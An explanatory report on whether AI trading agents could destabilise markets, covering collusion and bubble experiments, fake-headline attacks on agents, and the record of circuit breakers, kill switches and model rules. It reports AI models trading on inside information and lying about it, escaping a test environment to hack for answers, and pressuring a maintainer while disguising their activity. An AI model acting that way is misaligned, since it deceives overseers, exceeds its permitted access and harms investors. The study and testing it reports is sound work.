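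Comparing AI managers with rule-based ones could help separate the effects of the AI from those of the constraints. If both kinds sell together when they reach a loss limit, the limit is probably the cause. If only the AI managers sell together, their shared way of interpreting news is a more likely cause. The planned comparison doesn't include human managers, so it won't show whether replacing people with AI would make markets safer.

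### From simulated markets to real ones

In a simulated market, researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. Ross and colleagues replaced mixed commentary with false commentary and saw the errors grow, which nobody could do on a stock exchange. Experiments like this can show that a mechanism works and which conditions strengthen it. They can also reveal surprises, as when the trial-and-error investors fled a sound fund.

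These experiments cannot show how often such events would happen or how large they would be, because the researchers choose the share of AI traders, the effect of each order on the price, and what everyone reads. Real markets may also correct some errors. If AI traders sold a share worth $120 for $95, a fund that distrusted the commentary could buy it and profit. A market with only misled AI traders has no such fund. But real funds borrow, and in August 2007 and October 2025 traders who had borrowed had to sell before prices recovered.

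The agents are also simplified. A bank would give its agent private data, risk limits and its own instructions, and the ECB experiment shows that wording alone can change how many investors run. Real agents could therefore be less alike than 30 copies of DeepSeek with the same prompt, or more alike if the banks all have similar risk limits.

Live trading data would be better evidence, and suitable measures already exist. One compares the share of fund managers buying a stock with the share expected if they decided independently. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, found no study that applied such a measure to agents in live markets. Regulators could apply one to account records like those from the Flash Crash if they also knew which AI model, if any, ran each account.

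## Experiments: do AI traders collude, manipulate prices or break rules?

The AI traders that moved together in simulated markets did harm by accident, mostly by making the same mistake at the same time. Other experiments test whether AI traders will harm other investors to make money. In simulations, AI traders have learned to stop competing and to create price bubbles, and one traded on inside information and lied about it. These experiments cover only traders and prices, so they can't show whether such behaviour would bring down banks or the wider economy.

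### Profits from holding back

Suppose most investors think a share is worth $100, but two traders know it is worth $112. Every share they buy raises the price by $1, so the more they buy, the less they earn on each share.

| What the two traders do | Price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compete, buying 4 shares each | $108 | $16 each |
| Hold back, buying 3 shares each | $106 | $18 each |
| One buys 4.5 while the other buys 3 | $107.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

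Two traders both earn more if both hold back, but each could earn still more by cheating. Economists have therefore usually assumed that people need to talk to each other to collude.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two AI traders into a simulated market with this structure. The traders used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that led investors to pull their money out of a sound fund in the European Central Bank experiment. They could not communicate, and each saw only the asset's true value, its value in the previous round and the previous price. They still learned to hold back, in one of two ways depending on the market.

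When there was little random trading, the AI traders learned to punish cheating. After training them, the researchers pushed the price away from its normal level. The traders ignored a small push. After a larger one, both traded aggressively in the next round and slightly aggressively in the one after, which cut both their profits. In the example above, cheating gains a trader $2.25 once, and each later round of full competition costs it $2, so two such rounds make cheating unprofitable. When the researchers hid the previous price from the traders, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the traders had been using the price to monitor each other.

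Punishment also requires many investors who ignore news about the asset and buy when it looks cheap compared with its usual price. Traders must be able to detect cheating from the price, but the price can't reveal so much of their information that they have no profit left to protect. Dou and colleagues prove that these two conditions can't both hold if random trading is heavy or if there are too few investors who ignore news.

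In those markets, the AI traders held back because of a shared learning error, again the hot stove effect. A large purchase loses a lot of money if other people happen to buy at the same time and drive up the price, and a program that has suffered such a loss rarely tries large orders again. Each trader ends up placing smaller orders, which leaves a better price for the other. The traders did not react when the researchers pushed the price, so they were not punishing anyone.

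More random trading made the punishment strategy less profitable and the learning error more profitable. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) calls the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". With either one, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less information.

### How much the collusion result proves

When there was little random trading, the AI traders earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. That was roughly three-quarters of the gain available to a perfect cartel, which is only 12.5% in the example above. Other investors would get slightly worse prices as a result. This gives regulators a reason to care about competition, but colluding traders need the market to keep working, so the link to a crisis is indirect. Collusion could make the market less liquid and therefore less able to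 absorb a fire sale.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's abstract says there was none. The objection is fair for the learning error, since two overly cautious traders are not conspiring in any normal sense. It is weaker for the punishment strategy, where each trader's restraint depended on watching for cheating. Whether the behavior counts as collusion matters legally, because regulators look for communication or intent, but other investors lose money either way.

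A bigger problem is that the simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, in a market whose rules never changed. At one round a second during American trading hours, that would take between about three and 8,500 years. At a thousand rounds a second, it would take between about a day and eight and a half years. Firms could train their programs faster in a simulator, but the programs would then learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, and that cooperation might not carry over to real ones.

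The traders also ran identical algorithms with identical settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't essential. When they let the traders choose how sophisticated their own algorithms should be, they found that the traders might all settle on a crude one, since competing to have the best algorithm would lower everyone's profits. Real firms seem less likely to show this restraint, because the people who choose their software are paid to beat competitors.

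Goldstein argues that experiments on AI traders carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because the algorithms can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a simple Q-learning program, but language models sometimes detect that they are being tested. The simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. Real trading data can't settle the matter yet because, as Goldstein notes, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms.

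### Traders that plan a bubble

The AI traders in the collusion experiment reacted only to what had just happened. In a follow-up, the same three economists gave them planning modules to let them consider how today's trades would change tomorrow's opportunities. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) publicised this work in October.

The simulated market, which Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes, has three main groups:

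- a few informed speculators, which are the AI traders
- feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall
- arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited capacity to do so

The feedback investors make a bubble profitable for speculators. Suppose a share is worth $100 and every share bought or sold moves the price by $1. If speculators buy 10 shares, they push the price to $110 and pay an average of about $105 a share. If nobody follows them, selling pushes the price back to $100, so they also receive about $105 a share and gain nothing. But if the rise attracts feedback investors who push the price to $125, the speculators can sell for an average of about $120 a share and make about $150 in total.

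Cooperating on this is harder than holding back. At $125, the first speculator to sell gets the best price, so each wants to sell before the others. Cheating is also hard to punish if no large bubble has formed. The AI speculators overcame both problems without communicating, using a more complicated version of the price-based punishment. When feedback trading was strong, they learned to push the price too high after a real increase in value and then sell together. In slides, Goldstein (2026) calls the ending a "crash-like reversal". The speculators can also do the reverse, driving the price below the asset's true value and buying.

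Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI destabilising a market on purpose, if "on purpose" means for profit. The result depends on strong feedback trading and on arbitrageurs who can't correct the price. Both occur in real markets, but the simulation doesn't show how often they occur together or how large a real bubble would be.

The feedback investors might also be AI. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that language-model traders share human habits, such as expecting recent price movements to continue, and act on their expectations more consistently than ordinary investors do. In principle, planning algorithms could make money from thousands of language-model traders that chase rising prices. Neither experiment tests this combination, and *Dissecting AI Trading* also finds that different instructions can change these habits.

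Two other simulations make it more believable that programs could learn to manipulate markets. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites work by Shearer and colleagues in which a program trained only to make a profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that others rely on. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) compares a learning program with a conventional strategy that has to estimate how orders move prices. It concludes that learning algorithms can exploit markets in which an order's effect on the price isn't proportional to its size.

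### Could an AI learn to cause a crisis?

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a model might learn that market stress gives it more chances to make money, and then act to make stress more likely.

A model could plausibly learn that market stress is profitable. Traders who are fast and have cash often do well in volatile markets, and this pattern would appear in the model's data. There is also some experimental evidence that a model could learn to cause the stress, since the planning traders learned to cause price swings because they profited from them.

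Any link from these experiments to an economic collapse is conjecture. A bubble in one simulated asset is very different from stress across the financial system, and no experiment here has an AI trader causing a bank run or a freeze in lending. A program that needs 20 million rounds of trial and error also can't learn much from events as rare as systemic crises. Developers could train it on simulated crises instead, but it would learn to cause them only if its trades affected whether they happened.

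A language model might not need the practice, because it can learn from accounts of people who have done this. Brunnermeier mentions George Soros, whose fund bet about $10 billion against the pound in 1992 and made roughly $1 billion when Britain abandoned its fixed exchange rate. A capable model could explain that trade. The evidence on whether a model managing money would try something similar without being asked comes from tests of whether models follow rules.

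### The insider-trading test

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a portfolio for an imaginary company. The company was doing badly, and its manager was pressing for better results. A colleague then told the model about a merger that was not yet public. The manager had made clear that trading on such information was unacceptable.

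GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs. In roughly nine out of ten of those, it hid the real reason from its manager, for instance by saying it had followed market trends. It usually still hid the reason when the manager asked directly. Nobody had told it to break the rule or to lie, and its private notes identified the tip as inside information. It broke the rule less often when it was under less pressure or had stronger warnings.

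This was one scripted situation, designed to tempt the model, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported that special training had cut how often OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules, from 13% to 0.4% across a varied set of tests. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

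Brunnermeier describes two more recent cases, from cybersecurity rather than trading. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into part of the AI company Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers. In the most serious of the UK AI Security Institute's cases, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In both cases the developers' usual safeguards were partly or fully off. Newer models can still break rules to reach a goal, and sometimes hide it, but these tests don't measure how often they would do so on a trading desk.

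Human traders have done the same with large sums. Brunnermeier's examples are Nick Leeson at Barings, Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS. Leeson's losses of £827 million destroyed Barings in 1995. Kerviel lost €4.9 billion and Adoboli about $2.3 billion, but their banks survived. None of the three caused a systemic crisis. An AI trader could do more damage than Leeson if copies of it at many banks broke the same rule under the same pressure.

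### Criminals and states

Someone who wants to cause a crash could use AI even if the AI has no bad goals of its own. People used false news to move markets long before AI. Danielsson compares deepfakes with a fraud in 1814, when a man in uniform arrived in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead. The London market rose before the hoax was exposed. In 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value and recovered within minutes.

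*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a September 2026 study, sorts attacks involving AI trading agents into three classes: corrupting the information that agents read, interfering with the agents themselves, and using hijacked agents to disrupt the market for everyone else. The study examined 15 academic designs for trading agents. None checked both where a piece of news came from and whether other sources supported it.

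The researchers then gave three 2026 language models a fake headline, along with several hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a false press release in 2000 that cut the technology company Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold everything they held. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, a single fake headline caused a crash in every run. Even without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a 9.2% crash, the size of the one in May 2010, into a 17.3% crash.

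These designs come from research papers, and none of the seven that published their code included the part that sends orders to a market. A bank would presumably add its own checks, but small investors may have fewer. The study says the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026. If the average account held $10,000, they would hold $1.5 billion in total, a little over a third of the size of the sale that set off the Flash Crash. That amount is small compared with the whole market but very large for the shares of a little-traded company.

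A state could do more than a criminal because it doesn't have to make a profit. It could also combine false news with a cyber attack on banks, so people couldn't easily check whether the news was true.

### What stands in the way of a deliberate collapse

Moving a large market takes a lot of money, but less when there are few buyers. At the worst point of the Flash Crash, buyers were bidding for only about 1% as many E-mini futures as they had that morning. An attacker who waits for a nervous day can therefore cause a plunge with far less money. Keeping prices down costs much more, because the attacker has to keep selling as buyers return.

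Those buyers are the second obstacle, since anyone who has cash and assesses the facts calmly can profit from a price that is too low. Rivals can also exploit a position that is too large to hide, as hedge funds did when they traded against the London Whale. Soros succeeded in 1992 because the pound was already hard to defend and many others were selling it too. Britain's economy still grew the following year.

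Surveillance is less reliable, as the long delay in charging Navinder Sarao showed. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* cites a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman in which a program's spoofing became less effective as the program adapted to evade better and better detectors. The paper adds that more sophisticated strategies could still emerge.

Position limits, which cap how much one trader may hold, stop a single firm from building up a dominant stake, but many firms can still do so together. With a limit of 5%, for example, eight firms can hold a combined 40% of a market.

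Most of these obstacles weaken if many firms run the same model. An attacker who can fool that model with a false report doesn't need much capital, because the firms using it do the selling. Fewer rivals take the other side, since many have misread the same news. Position limits and surveillance are both aimed at single large traders, and Brunnermeier points out that if many AI traders cooperate without communicating, none of them may be large enough to identify as the manipulator.

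However, sharing a model doesn't guarantee cooperation. Copies of the same language model made different choices about whether to leave a fund when each had to guess what the others would do. The planning traders did learn to cooperate, but through repeated practice in a market suited to cooperation.

A shared model doesn't make a collapse profitable either. Someone who has bet on a crash needs a solvent bank or clearing house to pay out afterwards, and exchanges may cancel the most extreme trades, as they did in 2010. A trader seeking profit therefore has good reason to stop at a sharp fall, but could misjudge how much stress the financial system can take. An attacker who wants to cause damage has no such reason to stop, so a hostile state is a more plausible cause of a deliberate collapse than a profit-seeking algorithm.

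## Safeguards that halt or limit trading, and their record

Selling set off by a fake headline or a faulty program does more damage the longer it lasts. Brokers, exchanges and clearing houses therefore have controls that block orders, pause trading or absorb losses. They added most of these controls after crashes, so the controls suit failures that have already happened.

### Checks before an order is sent

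A broker's software can refuse an order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) required such checks in the United States six months after the Flash Crash. This Market Access Rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), makes brokers block orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, that look like duplicates, or that have an unreasonable price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

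The rule was already in force in 2012, but Knight Capital had not connected its position limit to the software that sent its orders.

European Union rules that took effect in 2018 also require firms to test their trading algorithms, including at twice their highest message volume of the previous six months. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the rest through to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%. The trader had received 711 warnings in a single pop-up window and could dismiss them without reading them all.

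The checks prevented a much larger accident, but a warning traders can dismiss is much weaker than a limit nobody at the trading desk can override. The checks also can't catch a normal-sized order that is a bad idea.

### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a program that is already trading. The EU requires firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and exchanges need a similar control in case a firm fails to act.

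Knight was losing around $10 million a minute, so a kill switch triggered after five minutes might have limited the loss to about $50 million. But a kill switch cancels orders and doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight's unwanted positions had built up at a steady rate, it would still have held about $740 million of them, and someone would have had to decide what to do with them.

An AI agent needs a kill switch that does not depend on the agent to work. None of the 15 academic designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. The study also cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. Banks use AI for much besides trading, so the figure is weak evidence about trading programs.

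### Price limits on single shares

American exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes this system, called Limit Up-Limit Down. For a large company's shares, the limits are usually 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, the shares can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell stays at the lower limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

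Prices reached a limit about 97,000 times in 2025, but only 10,763 of these cases led to a pause, an average of about 43 per trading day. Most were in smaller companies' shares.

Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price swings were rarer under this system than before single-share limits existed. Other market conditions changed between the two periods, so the limits may not be the only cause.

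Because the limits follow the price, they don't stop a steady decline. A share that lost 1% a minute would stay within them and be down 45% after an hour.

The system did badly on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy caused heavy selling as the American market opened. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* says that safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the shares these funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened.

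If a fund holds $100 of shares but trades at $90, traders normally buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. They can't do this safely if half the shares have no current price. The safeguard on the shares therefore kept away buyers who would have supported the funds' prices, and those prices fell far enough to trigger the funds' own safeguard. An SEC study concluded that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

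One easily fixed flaw was that, if a share opened without a trade, the system based its first limits on the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers. If those offers were $10 and $50 for a share worth $20, the midpoint would be $30, and $20 would fall outside the limits. The exchanges switched to using the previous day's closing price in such cases. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then fell by more than 75%.

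### Halting the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker automatically stops trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount. The usual argument for it, given in *Critical Market Crashes*, is that brokers need time to reach clients and get new instructions or more cash.

The United States has had trouble choosing the right trigger. In October 1997, its circuit breaker stopped trading after a fall of only 4.5%, and a second halt at about 7% closed the market early. The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%, which was too high to halt trading during the Flash Crash. Under the 2012 rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the afternoon, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

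The new rules first came into use in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The table is based on the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Start of the halt | Lowest point | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
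| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism for halting trading worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But staff at the main futures exchange had to stop trading by hand, about a minute late, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through despite the halts.

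It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed investors. The working group thinks they did, because prices became less jumpy after trading resumed. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased, according to DerivSource, although Investment Executive reports that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Both groups represent exchanges, which were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without a halt. The index fell further after all four halts. The pandemic was a good reason for shares to be worth less, so these falls don't mean the halts failed, but they show that a circuit breaker can't prevent a large fall that has a real cause.

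### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker might also cause the fall it is supposed to interrupt. If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose an investor has to raise cash today and can sell a share now for $94. If the market stays open, the investor can expect to get $95 by waiting. If it closes for the day, the share will be worth $93, and missing the deadline will cost another $10, leaving $83. Waiting is worth 95 − 12p dollars on average, where p is the chance of a closure. If p is above one in twelve, the investor does better by selling immediately, and each such sale raises p for everyone else.

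China seemed to provide an extreme example in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33 p.m., minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both limits by 9:58 a.m., so investors could trade for less than 15 minutes that day. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, as Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported.

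Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a limit, which did not happen in a comparison period without circuit breakers. Traders wanted to sell more, but offers to buy did not increase. The overall chance of a price fall and the ordinary level of volatility did not change. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues present a model in which volatility does rise sharply near the limit, and they report that their data support it.

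The Chinese evidence covers only four trading days. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news, but a weak manufacturing survey came out on 4 January and the central bank set a lower exchange rate for the yuan on 7 January. Some of the selling would probably have happened anyway.

The American working group found no magnet effect in March 2020. The S&P 500 stopped falling at 6.1% on 11 March, short of the first limit of 7%, and at 12.2% on 16 March, close to the second limit. This is also weak evidence, because three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, leaving little trading before the halts to study.

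The rule's design may explain much of the difference. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market for the day. The American limits of 1997 were similar, and officials later suspected that they too had added to the selling. Under the current American rules, a trader who fails to sell before the first halt waits only 15 minutes, and the market has to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one.

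### Cancelled trades

When other controls fail, an exchange can cancel trades at obviously wrong prices, as American exchanges did after the Flash Crash. This protects people who sold shares for one cent, but it can hurt those who bought during the plunge. Suppose a trader buys a $40 share for $15 and sells it for $39 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share without owning it and may have to buy one for $40. Traders who fear this may stay away when the market most needs buyers, so a clear rule announced in advance is better than deciding afterwards which trades to cancel.

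In March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange doubled in a few hours to more than $100,000 a tonne. Overnight staff had widened and at one point disabled the exchange's automatic price limits. The exchange then cancelled about $12 billion of trades, saying that several of its members could otherwise have defaulted because they would have had to find almost $20 billion in cash.

### Margin and default funds

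That cash is called margin, a deposit against losses. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and pays the winner even if the loser defaults. It collects an initial deposit from each side and demands more as losses grow. If a member defaults, the clearing house usually uses that member's deposit first, then some of its own money, then a default fund that all members have paid into.

Clearing houses' safeguards against a trader's default worked in 2008, when the London clearing house LCH dealt with Lehman Brothers' $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate contracts without using up Lehman's deposit. They came closer to failing in September 2018, when one Norwegian electricity trader's losses exceeded his deposit at Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house and used up about €107 million of a €166 million default fund.

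Margin, the deposit traders must post on each contract, protects the clearing house but can spread selling to other markets. If the deposit is $2,000 and volatility doubles, the clearing house may raise it to $4,000. A fund with 1,000 contracts must then find $2 million at short notice, even if it has lost nothing, and may sell other assets to get it. Clearing houses' margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion worldwide in March 2020.

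Clearing houses use financial models to set these deposits. An AI system looking for high returns on little capital might therefore find positions whose risk the model underestimates, as Brunnermeier's imaginary trading system exploits a limit on value-at-risk. If many firms held those positions, the default fund could be too small to cover the losses.

### Markets without a common halt

The American rules were written for shares that trade during the day. The main exchanges scheduled overnight trading to begin late Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly to serve overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The existing limits on single shares apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., and are 5% for most large shares. The New York Stock Exchange planned 20% limits for its overnight session, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight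 stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) also mentions temporary volatility protections and revised halt rules, which no crash has yet tested.

Crypto has no common circuit breaker, so the liquidations of October 2025 continued from one exchange to the next. Currencies and most government bonds trade directly between dealers and on many platforms, so no single exchange can halt trading. When Switzerland stopped holding down the franc in January 2015, the currency jumped so far within minutes that some traders lost more than they had deposited with their brokers, and the British broker Alpari failed.

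Halting trading in only part of a market can make a fall worse. In October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading, then quickly recovered most of the loss. During the fall, trading in pound futures paused automatically. Central banks that investigated thought the pause had probably encouraged dealers outside the futures market to withdraw, because they used futures prices as a guide.

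A halt in one country can also lead investors to sell in another country, or to sell similar assets that are still trading. A fund that can't sell American shares might sell European shares or bonds instead. About 4,400 contracts traded during the futures exchange's one-minute delay in March 2020, and software can do far more in a minute than people can.

### What AI agents change

A halt is most useful if people can find out what is wrong before it ends. Fifteen minutes is probably enough to expose a fake headline, since the market recovered from the 2013 White House hoax within minutes, but it is not enough to value thousands of contracts that only an AI system can price. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to understand a much simpler fault and made it worse. AI traders might also reach the same conclusion after the halt as before it, unless someone corrects their information.

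Some AI-driven crashes may not trigger the existing limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated crashes caused by fake headlines, and the five-minute pause for single shares was not triggered in any of 300 runs, possibly because a pause requires 15 seconds at the price limit and the agents sold everything almost at once. Automatic freezes and strict loss limits outside the AI model did prevent the crashes. A loss limit that blocks further orders reduces selling, but one that automatically sells the position could add to it.

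A kill switch at one firm also does little if a hundred other firms' agents are making the same trade. Each firm may see its own agent behaving normally and within its limits. Pre-trade checks have the same weakness, since thousands of small accounts could sell the same share without any exceeding its limit.

### Proposals for an AI-specific halt

In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She posed this as a question for research with simulated markets and did not propose a new rule. She also asked whether AI agents' objectives could include the public interest, and said that having a person approve every action is probably unrealistic.

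An authority could stop all trading or only the AI programs. Stopping only the programs may be less precise than it sounds, because some of them may be buying. For example, if people and programs together want to sell 100 shares a minute and buy 90, stopping programs that are only buying would widen the 10-share gap.

| | Programs sell 60, buy 30 | Programs sell 60, buy 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders left after stopping the programs | Sell 40, buy 60 | Sell 40, buy 20 |
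| Result | The shortage of buyers disappears | The shortage doubles from 10 to 20 |

The authority would need to know within seconds which case it was facing and which orders came from AI. EU firms already have to record which algorithm made each trading decision, but those records don't show whether several firms' algorithms rely on the same AI model. A general halt avoids this problem because it stops everyone from trading. But borrowers then can't sell assets to raise cash, which their lenders may still want.

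On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US Congress sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about AI agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order size, and whether it had studied herding or the danger that agents act on manipulated information. They also asked whether brokers keep their usual legal duties when a customer uses an outside AI agent, and whether Congress needs to change the law.

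Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that several brokers had introduced AI-agent trading within about four months, and that Robinhood said it did not control, supervise or audit the agents its customers connected. The Market Access Rule still requires a broker to check the orders it sends to an exchange, whether a person or an AI agent wrote them. But the rule mainly limits the broker's own financial exposure, which is small when customers trade with their own cash, even if many of them sell at once. The legislators asked for answers by 31 July, but there appears to have been no public reply.

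## Safeguards for models, products and banks, and their record

A trading halt gives people time, but it doesn't fix a flawed model, an opaque product or a weak bank. Regulators have separate rules for each. The rules for models and products mostly depend on someone being able to understand the model or product, but bank capital absorbs losses even if nobody saw them coming.

### Checking a model

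From 2011, the main American standard for banks' financial models was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and two other bank regulators issued the same text. Both ask for "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts examine the model critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They assess the model's theory, assumptions and data, compare its results with what later happens, and keep monitoring it as markets change.

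The new guidance is looser, in that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, but still covers other machine-learning models, such as one that predicts mortgage defaults. Each bank therefore has to choose its own controls for generative AI and agents, the systems most relevant to Harari's scenario. The regulators plan to ask for information about these systems, according to KPMG.

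Britain's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It does not exempt AI, and the regulator also asks banks to consider similar checks on complex rule-based algorithms. The American guidance excludes software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

Validating a model is harder when nobody can explain how it reaches its results. The Federal Reserve suggests using tools that help interpret the model or comparing it with other models. But a comparison reveals only the errors that the models don't share, and Ross and colleagues found that language models made related errors when trading. If the model comes from an outside supplier, the bank may not be able to see its code or data.

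Validators can compare a model's results with real outcomes without being able to explain the model, but they need a lot of outcomes. For example, Brunnermeier's imaginary trading system makes a little money on 199 days out of 200 and loses a fortune on the other. A bank expects to exceed a one-in-100-day loss limit two or three times in 250 trading days, and international rules accept up to four. This system would pass that test about 99% of the time, and in 29% of years validators would see no large loss at all.

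A model that changes is even harder to test. Suppose a bank retrains its risk model every week, and one version is so poor that losses exceed the limit on 3% of days instead of 1%. That version still has an 86% chance of completing its five days without a breach, compared with 95% for a correct model. The bank would replace the model many times before validators had enough data to tell a poor version from a correct one.

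Validation also depends on the people who do it. SR 11-7 was already in force when JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty risk model behind the London Whale losses. The bank's own inquiry found that they had approved it despite noting that its spreadsheets, into which data was copied by hand, were prone to error. Even perfect validation would not have prevented the losses of August 2007, because a bank's validators can't see other firms' positions.

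### Rules for products

No general rule in the United States, Britain or the European Union stops professional investors from buying a product merely because nobody can understand it. Some rules come close, and most of them concern securitisations, which include CDOs.

The best-known rule requires the seller to keep at least 5% of the risk. Suppose a bank sells a pool of loans for $100 million, but because of careless lending the loans are worth only $60 million. A $1 million check would have caught the problem. A bank that sells everything has no financial reason to pay for the check. If it has to keep 5%, it bears $2 million of the $40 million loss, which is more than the check costs.

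Risk retention does much less to deter a bank that knows the loans are bad. The bank would receive $95 million for claims worth $57 million, and its own share would be worth $3 million instead of $5 million. The rule also doesn't help in Harari's scenario, where nobody understands the product well enough, because it addresses cases where the seller knows more than the buyer. A bank whose AI has designed a product could be as confident in it as investment banks were in their own CDOs.

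There is some evidence that the rule improves lending. The economist Craig Furfine found that after it took effect in the United States, securitised commercial mortgages were smaller relative to the value of the property. They also carried higher interest rates, so borrowers paid for some of the extra safety. The American rule has a large gap, because a court decided in 2018 that it doesn't apply to managers who buy company loans on the open market and package them.

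The EU has gone further and, since 2019, has mostly banned securitisations made out of other securitisations, such as the CDO-squared. It also gives a "simple, transparent and standardised" label to products that meet a long list of conditions. For example, the loans must be of a similar type, the seller must provide at least five years of data on how similar loans performed, and investors must get a model of how the payments work. The label is voluntary, but banks need less capital to hold labelled products. Before 2008, banks also needed less capital to hold products with an AAA rating, however complicated they were.

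The closest thing to a ban on incomprehensible products is an EU rule that professional investors must be able to show their supervisor that they thoroughly understand each securitisation they hold. This would stop an honest investor from buying a product that only an AI could value. But supervisors can't examine every purchase, and in June 2025 the European Commission proposed making the investor's checks less detailed. The rule also wouldn't cover a new kind of derivative that doesn't pool loans.

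European regulators can ban derivatives and other products. The law lists complexity among the factors they should consider, but to impose a ban they must also find a serious threat to investors, markets or financial stability. So far they have used this power mainly to protect ordinary consumers. In 2018 ESMA stopped firms from selling them binary options, bets that pay a fixed sum or nothing. Britain's FCA banned the sale of crypto derivatives to consumers in January 2021, partly because it thought consumers could not value them reliably.

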